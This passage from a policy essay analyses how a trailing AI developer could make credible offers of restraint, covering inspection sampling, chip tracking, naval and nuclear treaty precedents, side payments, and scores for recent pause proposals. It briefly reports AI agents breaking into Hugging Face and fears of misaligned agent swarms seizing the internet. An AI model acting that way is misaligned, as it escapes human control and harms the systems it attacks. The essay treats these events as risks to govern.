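A large data center runs too many jobs for inspectors to repeat them all, so they would check a random sample. Suppose that 1% of the declared jobs break the rule. Each randomly chosen job then has a 99% chance of being innocent, and the chance that 300 jobs include at least one violation is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of jobs in the data center hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 300. But if only one job in a thousand breaks the rule, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

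The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every violation they see. If they recognize only half, 300 checks will catch at least one violation 78% of the time. The calculation also assumes that a cheating developer breaks the rule often, but a developer that wants one forbidden model might need only one forbidden job. If it runs 10,000 jobs and one is forbidden, a sample of 300 will include that job 3% of the time.

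Inspectors can improve their chances of finding a forbidden training run by sampling hours of chip time instead of jobs, because a large run uses so many hours. If the run takes up 10% of all chip time, 30 randomly chosen hours have about a 96% chance of including some of it.

They must also check that the developer's list of jobs accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified jobs account for 97% of that, 216,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. With H100s, a developer could use a gap of that size each month to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than three months.

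Even perfect checks of declared jobs can't show what undeclared chips are doing. A developer that cheats in a hidden data center can keep every declared job within the rules, so inspectors could check 300,000 of them without finding a violation.

### Looking for undeclared chips

It is much harder to show that a country has no hidden data centers than to show that it has one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". A single discovery would disprove a country's claim that it has none, but inspectors could visit any number of empty warehouses without proving the claim.

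Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. As Barnett points out, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Suppose a country's factories have produced a million chips and inspectors find 950,000 in declared data centers. The other 50,000 may have broken or may be in a hidden data center. If the inspectors know total production only to within 10%, they can't be sure that any chips are missing.

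Other evidence can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply records with satellite images and other public information, power consumption data, intelligence work, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site that the country has not declared. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret program unnoticed. Military bases would remain a problem, because a government may refuse to admit inspectors even to a base that has no AI chips, and its rivals can't tell whether it is hiding any.

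There seem to be few good estimates of how long these checks would take to uncover a hidden site, and the Soviet cases differ too much from one another to supply one. It is easier to estimate how quickly the leader needs to find out, because it has to act before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, that time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over the first two years of a pause.

Suppose, using an invented number, that all the searching combined has a 10% chance each month of exposing a hidden site. The leader has a 72% chance of discovering the site within 12 months, but only a 45% chance within 5.74 months. The monthly chance would have to double to about 20% to restore the original 72% after two years. A trailing developer therefore shouldn't promise that its first inspection arrangements will be enough for a whole pause.

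### What disclosure costs a laggard

Smuggled chips may be the hardest for China to declare. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Barnett notes that smuggled ones may not appear in the financial and supply records that governments would use to trace them. Declaring them would give the United States evidence for prosecutions and tighter controls. But if China leaves them out and inspectors find them, they would look like the start of a secret program, even if a company had bought them only to run a chatbot.

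Washington could reduce this problem by promising not to punish anyone for chips that China declared before a set date. It might dislike rewarding smugglers, but it would learn where the chips were. Without such a promise, Beijing could begin with data centers that contain only Chinese chips, though others would notice which data centers it had left out.

Training records could also reveal distillation, the copying of American models that the House Homeland Security Committee complained about. An embedded evaluator who reads the training data may find answers that came from Claude or GPT. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to keep talking about AI safety despite accusations of AI theft, so the accusations don't rule out an agreement. A Chinese developer could promise to stop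 copying on a given date and open only the records made after it. This would protect the developer from punishment for past copying, but Washington would not learn how much of China's progress had depended on it.

Declarations would also show how far behind the laggard is. This transparency could endanger the laggard's security, because a leader that discovers its rival is weaker than it thought may decide to race ahead. But the discovery can also make the leader less afraid of being exploited. Gan calculates that deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the weaker follower in the main example. A laggard with few chips could therefore use an honest count to argue for lighter inspections. Because outsiders already have fair estimates of China's compute, Beijing may also have less to hide here than Khrushchev did.

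Chinese developers can't recall the open-weight models they have already released, and inspections in China can't control how people elsewhere use or modify them. China can therefore offer checks only on its companies' future releases. The leader will also want to know what someone could build by training the released models further, which experts can test without China's permission.

The amount of hardware that inspectors need to find will shrink over time as well. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centers. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If training methods became six times as efficient each year, the same chips could produce the same result in about eight months after one year of progress and in about 40 days after two. Scher and colleagues would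 restrict research to slow these gains, but inspectors would then have to check what researchers are working on, which is much harder than counting chips.

This affects a laggard more than a leader. A country that could never have hidden a frontier data center may later be able to hide a much smaller one that does the same work, so the leader has more reason to worry about that country over time.

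### What to offer first

A leader can already learn some things about a trailing developer without its permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centers, and separates those that need little or no access from those that need the suspected country's approval or special rules for hardware. A trailing developer acting alone can mainly give approval in advance, by publishing a list of its data centers, inviting inspectors and evaluators, and sealing its training records.

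The laggard needs the leader's help for the rest. The two governments would have to agree on a facility for repeating training runs, and the leader would have to provide American sales records and grant any amnesty for smuggled chips. The laggard could invite challenge inspections on its own, but it is unlikely to open military sites unless the leader does too.

The leader may not want to help. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers a deal in which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The deal could suit both if they expected AI development to continue, didn't think a short lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and worried more about having to make an emergency response to a surprise than about losing secrecy. If the leader thinks a few months' advantage could be decisive, better monitoring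 may not change its mind.

The table ranks the offers by how persuasive they would be relative to how much a country in China's position would give up by making them. The ranking is a judgment, and an official who worried mainly about hidden sites would put challenge inspections much higher.

| Rank | Offer | Persuasive value | Cost to the laggard | What it needs from the leader | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
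| 1 | Chip count at one known site | Moderate | Low; improves estimates of other sites | Inspectors | Ready |
| 2 | Limited connections at that site | High for that site | Moderate; no large training runs there | Inspectors who stay | Needs minor engineering |
| 3 | Published fingerprints of training records | Low at first, higher if inspectors open the records | Very low | Nothing | Basic tools ready |
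| 4 | Embedded evaluators | Moderate | Moderate; may reveal copying | Acceptance of the evaluators | Early pilots |
| 5 | National declaration of AI chips | High if records support it | High; reveals smuggled chips and weakness | Sales records and an amnesty | Counting ready, tracing incomplete |
| 6 | Repeating a sample of training work | High for declared chips | High; code and data leave the developer's control | A facility both sides trust | Rack-sized pilots |
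| 7 | Challenge inspections | Highest | Very high; may expose military sites | Usually the same access in return | Possible now with political agreement |
| 8 | Proofs of a model's answers | Low for a limit on training | 70 to 95 times normal computing for each proved answer | Agreement on which model to prove | Prototype |

The first two offers work best together. Counting the chips at the Huawei site would mostly confirm what Washington already suspects, but limiting their connections afterward would prevent a large data center from being used to train bigger models. Washington might still suspect that China was training them elsewhere, so Beijing could let American officials choose the next site from its published list.

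A trailing American company such as Meta should probably start with embedded evaluators. It has no military bases to protect and little reason to own smuggled chips, and its rivals have already let in some of the evaluators it would use. Giving evaluators the full access that Altman promised would also make Meta more open than OpenAI, and its rivals would find that hard to dismiss as an attempt to catch up.

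## Side payments and unequal terms

A leader may trust a laggard and have inspectors in the laggard's data centers, yet still refuse an agreement that would leave the leader worse off even if both sides kept to it. The laggard can then offer a side payment, the term *S* in the acceptance condition, or accept a stricter limit than the leader's. Sometimes the leader has to pay instead, since a laggard may want something in return for staying behind.

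Governments bargained over both kinds of compensation when they negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The case shows how countries trade unequal terms and what can go wrong afterward, but not how a trailing country can make its proposal credible, because a leading power proposed the treaty.

### Thirty ships

On November 12, 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington. He recalled the Tsar's failed appeal of 1898, then announced which ships he wanted to scrap. The United States would give up 15 old capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and 15 unfinished ones, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* put the American total at 845,740 tons. Under the plan in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Britain would scrap about 583,000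 tons and Japan about 449,000, and all three countries would stop building capital ships for at least ten years.

The United States did not yet have the largest navy. The historian Tadashi Nakatani reports in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5. But the Americans had a huge building program, and Britain feared a race it expected to lose. The Americans were giving up a lead they expected to gain, as a leading AI developer would be. In return, they wanted capital ships fixed at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

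### Why Japan wanted seven

Japan asked for 10:10:7. Its navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. According to Nakatani, the US Navy had reached much the same conclusion, which is why the Americans insisted on 60%. Under the final US limit of 525,000 tons, the difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. Both navies thought that difference could decide a war, so neither could easily give way.

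Hughes held firm. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he instructed the ambassador to press Tokyo not to insist on a different ratio. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates and learned that Japan would accept 60% if it had to.

Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, had good reasons to settle. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, making it less of a threat. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* adds that Japan could gain security at sea without the great expense of a new generation of capital ships. In an unlimited race against a richer country, Japan might have ended up with much less than 60%.

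Kato's difficulty was defending the terms at home. On December 2 he told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he had asked himself "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people". *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record by Pell, reproduces this passage from the conference minutes.

### Bases and a battleship

Kato suggested that the United States stop adding to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and that Japan leave several of its own islands unfortified. The day before, Hughes had proposed a looser arrangement, in which either country could fortify its islands but the other could then end the naval agreement. Hughes now said he might consider a freeze if Japan accepted the whole package, including the ratio and a separate treaty on the Pacific. The final freeze covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii.

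Without strong bases in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have to fight far from its dockyards, so the freeze gave Japan back some of the safety it had lost in tonnage. It may have been a small sacrifice for the Americans. In the meeting that Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley observed that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and a general reported that the Army considered them indefensible. A side payment works best when the recipient values it much more than the giver does. (Many American naval officers in 1922 thought that the freeze gave away too much, so the price looked lower in hindsight.)

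Japan also wanted to keep the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping as an unfinished ship. Kato objected that it had already steamed 500 miles and entered service two days earlier. Japan offered to scrap the older *Settsu* instead, according to the newspaper report *Smaller Navies*.

That would have given Japan two battleships of the latest design. To restore the balance, the United States completed two ships that were about 90% finished and scrapped two older ones, while Britain was allowed to build two new ships and agreed to scrap four. The American allowance rose from 500,650 tons to 525,850, according to the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922). So an exception for one Japanese ship led to four more new ships for the other two navies. If an AI agreement let one developer finish a model that was nearly trained, its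 rivals would probably ask for the same.

### Japan's exit

The treaty came into force in August 1923 and stopped the race in battleships, but governments went on to compete in cruisers, whose total tonnage it did not limit. Kato had overruled angry naval officers to get the agreement, and he died in 1923. From 1930, the dissenters in the navy challenged the treaty.

On December 29, 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the naval treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Tokyo wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system", and said Japan would discard half its navy if all three countries accepted a common maximum. This was a real offer from a laggard, and its fixed cap would have raised Japan from 60% of American strength to parity. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*,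 Hull (1934) expressed "genuine regret" at the notice but acknowledged that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. He supported equal security but not equal armaments.

Saito promised that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons; the treaty limit had been 35,000.

The freeze on bases expired with the rest of the treaty at the end of 1936. Britain had suggested renewing it separately, but American officials saw no reason to keep making a concession when Japan no longer gave anything in return. Norman Davis, who led their discussion, called the freeze "merely a link in a chain". But the Americans could not recover the years in which they might have built bases, so Japan kept part of the benefit of the freeze after leaving the treaty.

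The United States and Britain had offered Japan greater security in exchange for accepting a smaller fleet, and the bargain lasted more than 13 years. Japan's turn to military expansion might have ended any treaty. But while the freeze on island fortifications addressed Japanese strategists' security concerns, many of the treaty's opponents resented the fleet ratio itself, and leaving more islands unfortified would not have changed that. The INF Treaty's unequal cuts were easier to defend because they left both sides equal, with none of the missiles it covered.

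### Reactors for countries without bombs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 puts most of its members in a permanently unequal position. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV confirms their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Countries with advanced nuclear industries thus agreed to share technology in return for the others' promise. The nuclear-weapon states also promised to negotiate about disarmament.

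The bargain has lasted much longer than the Washington treaty. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to Article IV, since many members were under American protection or had no wish to build a bomb anyway. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

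Sharing civilian nuclear technology as a side payment also carried a risk, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main supplier countries then restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment, and developing countries complained that the suppliers were taking back what Article IV of the treaty had promised. Iran has cited the same article to defend its enrichment program.

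A supplier takes less risk by selling reactor fuel than by selling the plant that makes it. If the customer breaks its promise, the supplier can stop deliveries, and the reactor will eventually run out of fuel.

### Buying the warheads

In the 1990s the United States paid former Soviet republics to destroy or secure weapons that they could barely afford to guard. Congress began the program in 1991 at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The program paid to cut up missiles and bombers, destroy silos and protect storage sites. Much of the help came as equipment and services, which a government can't divert as easily as cash. Critics said the aid still freed Russian money for new weapons.

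In 1993 the United States also agreed to buy 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 bombs. Russia diluted the uranium into reactor fuel before shipping it, and American power companies used it to generate electricity. The United States paid Russia as it delivered the fuel, for a total of roughly $17 billion by the last delivery in 2013.

Most of the joint security work inside Russia ended in 2014, when relations collapsed over Ukraine. But the physical results lasted, because Russia couldn't restore demolished silos or get the uranium back from American reactors.

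Ukraine made a worse bargain. It inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. In return it received reactor fuel, American aid, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia broke its assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014. A government asked to give up something permanently in return for a promise will probably remember this.

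These deals are an imperfect guide to AI. The sellers were short of money and had more weapons than they could look after. China is rich and wants more chips, and both China and the United States expect AI to become more valuable.

### What a trailing developer could pay

A lower cap might please a leader most, but a ratio that mattered greatly for battleships would mean little for AI. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a ratio of 5:3 is worth

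ln (5/3) / ln 15 ≈ 0.19 years, or about ten weeks

An agreement that preserved the current gap in compute would require China to accept a ratio of about 7:1. Kato struggled to defend 5:3 at home, and Chinese leaders would find 7:1 far harder. A trailing company might accept unequal terms more easily if its rivals paid, since its shareholders care less about national standing.

Beijing could also act against chip smuggling. This would help the leader in two ways, because smuggled chips add to China's compute and would be useful in a secret program. Chinese police enforcing American export law would look odd, so Beijing might prefer to require Chinese registration for every advanced chip and seize unregistered ones.

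Ending the unauthorized copying of American models would protect American companies' revenue as well as their lead. The companies could put a price on that protection, which makes it easier to trade than a general promise of good behavior.

Critical minerals are already part of bargaining over technology. In November 2025 China suspended new controls on rare-earth exports for a year. In the same truce, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A laggard like China could offer a longer guarantee of supply. However, a leader may not see the end of a threat as a concession, and it will worry that China could stop deliveries again. The leader would have more reason to value a large stockpile delivered to its own warehouses.

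### What a leader could pay

Chinese developers seem to want chips more than anything else. Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, reported in May 2026 that leading Chinese labs say scarce compute is one of their main constraints, and that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge".

The leader could sell or lend chips under monitoring, or offer the use of chips in its own data centers. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for an agreement led by the United States and China. Countries that join could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that hold out could face sanctions. They concede that their agreement would give up the American technological lead, and justify this by the danger of racing. That argument persuades only a leader that already puts a high value on *G*, its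 gain from a kept agreement.

Access to the leader's models would help a laggard's businesses immediately. The leader could also share economic gains through cheap licenses or a fund that AI companies pay into. IFP, an American policy institute, suggested in 2026 that "pacing" could mean moving compute and staff away from the riskiest automated AI research and toward safety work or the wider use of existing models. Companies would still earn money to share under that kind of restraint, but Congress seems very unlikely to vote to send some of it to China.

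Safety research would be the easiest thing for the leader to give, since the leader also benefits if the laggard's models are less likely to escape control. But that shared benefit may make the research a weak incentive, because the laggard might expect to get it without offering anything in return.

| Payment | Who pays | Attraction | Main danger | Can the payer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
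| Lower cap | Laggard | Keeps the leader ahead | Resentment at home | Yes, by leaving |
| Action against chip smuggling | Laggard | Fewer chips for secret work | Hard to measure the effort | Yes |
| End to copying of models | Laggard | Protects the leader's lead and revenue | Copying through hidden accounts | Yes |
| Critical minerals | Laggard | Supplies the leader's industry | May speed up the leader's chip building | Future deliveries only |
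| Access to models | Leader | Useful immediately | Helps the laggard copy | Yes, but not what it has copied |
| Share of economic gains | Leader | Compensates for lost growth | Money can pay for research | Future payments only |
| Safety research | Leader | Reduces danger for both | Some methods also improve capability | No |
| Chips under monitoring | Leader | Meets the laggard's main need | Helps the laggard catch up | Easily if the leader hosts them |

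### Who has shown interest

Several leading figures have said they would support managing the pace of AI development. IFP names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI development. None of these statements includes an offer to pay a rival for restraint.

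Other statements suggest the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trails the American leaders, wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification. But it also recommends stronger chip controls and action against copying, partly to give the United States more leverage. Building leverage first makes sense if the United States later uses it to get an agreement. But China has no reason to make concessions over the controls if the United States never intends to relax them.

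The American government has been willing to allow chip exports in return for money. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. Allowing these sales without asking for restraint leaves the United States with less to offer in a later deal.

### Rewards that close the gap

A leader that pays the laggard in chips may help it catch up faster, which is what the leader fears. Suppose the leader has seven units of compute and the laggard has one, and the leader gives the laggard chips worth half a unit. The ratio falls from 7:1 to about 4.7:1. At the same 15-fold annual growth, the leader's lead shrinks from 8.6 months to 6.8.

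The reward also raises *L*, the leader's loss if the laggard exploits the agreement. In the worked example, an offer with a costly step and verification was worth +0.30 to the leader. If extra chips raised *L* from 1.5 to 2, the same offer would be worth only +0.16, even if the chips cost the leader nothing.

As with reactor fuel, the leader is safer supplying a service. It could host the chips at home and let Chinese customers use them remotely, so it could cut off their access within minutes of a violation. If Beijing insisted on having the chips in China, inspectors could limit the connections between them to prevent large training runs.

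This protection will weaken as AI takes over more AI research. A chip that runs a chatbot today might run an automated researcher next year, so the parties would have to restrict which models the chips run as well as how they are connected. Giving the laggard access to models has a similar problem, because it makes distillation easier. The leader could offer finished services, such as medical advice or translation, and withhold the general-purpose model. The laggard would then gain less from copying, but the payment would also be worth less to it.

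A guaranteed supply of minerals can also defeat its purpose, because a laggard that sincerely wants the leader to slow down would be giving it materials to build more hardware. The laggard could reduce the harm by limiting the guarantee to uses outside AI, but minerals are hard to trace once a factory has bought them.

A leader should also ask whether its lead would last long enough to be worth compensation. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A leader that shares this expectation should accept a smaller payment for giving up its lead.

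### Paying in advance or on delivery

If the laggard pays the leader, it can often gain by paying early. For example, if the laggard delivers a stockpile of minerals before the agreement starts, the leader keeps it even if the laggard later cheats. A large enough stockpile may also be a costly signal that the laggard intends to comply.

A leader usually does better to pay as the laggard complies. Call the cost of its payment *C*. If it pays in advance, its expected value from the agreement is

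*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C*

If it pays only a laggard that complies, the value is

*p*(*G* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*L*

With *p* at 0.72, *G* at 1 and *L* at 1.5, paying 0.35 in advance lowers the verified offer's value to the leader from +0.30 to −0.05, so the leader refuses. If the same amount is due only on compliance, the value is about +0.05 and the leader accepts. This assumes that an opportunist never collects, but one that catches up by permitted means would comply and also be paid.

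Spreading payments out also gives the laggard a reason to keep complying, but that reason weakens as the payments run out. Suppose cheating is worth 2, the leader has a 50% chance of discovering it, and the only penalty is losing the remaining payments. The remaining payments must total at least 4 to deter cheating. With ten yearly payments of 1, the laggard can expect to gain by cheating after the seventh, when only three are left. The leader could make the last payments larger, or keep paying for as long as the restraint lasts.

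But payment after compliance requires the laggard to trust the leader. A new American president could refuse to send the promised chips after the Chinese government had delayed its data centers. The two sides can limit this risk by exchanging small amounts at a time, as in the uranium deal, or by having a neutral country hold money and release it when inspectors report compliance. A neutral country could hold chips too, but they lose value quickly in storage. With hosted computing, the leader can avoid this waste by granting another month's use after each satisfactory inspection and selling the time to someone else if the laggard fails one.

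## Judging the AI proposals made so far and building a better one

A leader can judge a proposal for AI restraint by what it limits, what the proposer gives up, how others could check it, and who would make up for any unequal loss. No proposal since 2023 does well on all four. Beijing has never publicly proposed slowing frontier AI, so a Chinese offer of restraint is still hypothetical.

### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

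On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had incorporated an AI company in Nevada, now known as xAI, on March 9. Reporters found the filing in April.

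Musk was about as far behind OpenAI as a competitor can be, because he had a company but no model. Under the letter's terms he could still hire researchers, buy chips and train anything up to the level of GPT-4, so he could have obeyed it completely and spent the six months catching up. The laboratories didn't pause, and xAI released its first model, Grok, that November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests, so training it wouldn't have broken the pause.

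Musk may still have been sincere. He had warned about AI for years and had given the institute millions of dollars. When he launched xAI publicly in July 2023, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think it realistic. An opportunist could have said the same. Musk could have distinguished himself from one by promising in March that his new company would hire nobody and buy no chips for those six months. That promise would have defeated an opportunist's purpose in signing but taken little from a sincere signatory.

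Most of the more than 30,000 signatories had no AI company to protect, so Musk's motives were a poor reason to reject the letter. But the letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and offered no way to verify one. Amodei has since also objected that a pause "made little sense back then", because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023. If he is right, the gain from a kept agreement (*G*) was small, and better evidence of Musk's sincerity wouldn't have made it larger.

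In September 2026 Musk again backed a slowdown, this time one proposed by Amodei. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) called it a rare point of agreement among Musk, Altman and Amodei. By then SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, was running the world's largest AI data center, so he had less to gain from a halt than in 2023. That makes his support a little more believable, but agreeing with a rival's essay is weak evidence that he means it unless he also limits his own company.

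### What Beijing has proposed

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of principles that includes human control of AI and every country's equal right to develop it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng, 2026), a People's Daily commentary, describes the purpose of both efforts as promoting safety through openness and cooperation. By July 2026 China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

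At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Xi said that governments must ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In the same speech he compared AI to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary from the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, explained that stability without speed is stagnation and that speed without stability is reckless. The choice of image suggests that the Chinese government did not want to slow down.

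A week later, the journal's website published Zhong's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a response to the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk and asked the world's leading AI companies to develop models prudently and with guardrails. But he ruled out refusing to develop AI and wanted governments to speed up regulation instead.

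Chinese officials sounded more worried in the autumn. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Beijing was dismissing American calls for a slowdown at the same time. Then in mid-November *Qiushi* published an article on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), but the article didn't call for a slowdown either.

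The *Qiushi* article is still useful evidence. A leader judging a future Chinese offer has to estimate how many Chinese officials believe in the danger, and this article should raise that estimate somewhat. But it may express only the journal's view, and a leader can't learn from it what Beijing would give up.

### How Washington has read the proposals

American officials have mostly treated China's efforts to shape international AI rules as part of the competition. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, three days before Li's proposal, had a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Because he objected to that kind of institution, a better-drafted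 Chinese text would probably not have won him over.

Officials responded to the American calls for a slowdown in much the same way. Qi (2026) collected their statements from September 2026 in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build, but thought it important to stay ahead.

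Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators in turn said Washington had wanted AI talks only because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Each side therefore took the other's interest in talking as a sign of weakness, which makes it risky for either to go first.

### A slowdown proposed from in front

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing the frontier. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might attempt. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

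His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted at once, then coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with China. He insisted that America could pace AI development without giving up its lead. He also called for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

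Two Chinese ministries replied to different American statements around that time, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. On September 14 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about Amodei's essay, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry responded to an accusation by the FBI and two other American agencies that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models. It called the accusation groundless and said that the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry.

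The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom expert whom Qi interviewed, argued that companies want everyone else to slow down when they find it harder to stay ahead, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Ma is suspicious of the leader's motives rather than a trailing developer's, and expects a leader to use a pause to stay ahead.

Ma had some grounds for this. If both countries had accepted Amodei's plan, China would have slowed down, stayed behind and remained cut off from the best chips, and would have gained only a reduction in danger. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Associated Press report what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute. Amodei had no compensation to offer, and he couldn't have promised any on Washington's behalf.

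But Ma's prediction may be too cynical. Anthropic let evaluators in before its rivals agreed to anything comparable, and an opportunistic leader would have had little reason to do that. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also taken first steps toward the law he proposed, which would include limits on the speed of automated AI research. But he still wanted to "hold the line" on export controls, so the offer to China hadn't improved.

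### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The meeting produced no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though neither government published much detail. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gave the most specific account, in which Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. This broadened a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent stressed that the agreement had nothing to do with competition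 and American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Neither meeting limited how fast anyone develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new controls as a test of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

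The table scores each proposal by how well it would persuade the other side that the proposer intends to restrain itself. A score of 0 means the element is missing, 1 means it is weak, and 2 means it is strong. The scores are judgments. They don't measure how useful a proposal is, since an incident channel, for example, could prevent a disaster without restraining anyone.

| Proposal | Scope | Sacrifice by the proposer | Checks | Payments | Total out of 8 |
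|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's signature on the pause letter, 2023 | 1: a clear halt that left him free to catch up | 0 | 0: no method | 0 | 1 |
| Musk's support for a slowdown, 2026 | 0: no limit named | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China's governance proposals, 2023–26 | 0: no limit on development | 0 | 0 | 1: AI training for developing countries, nothing for the leader | 1 |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | 1: speed limits without numbers | 1: Anthropic admitted evaluators first | 1: evaluators at Anthropic, no method for China | 0: chip controls stay | 3 |
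| Trump–Xi agreements, 2026 | 1: narrow, and outside AI development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The case against any agreement

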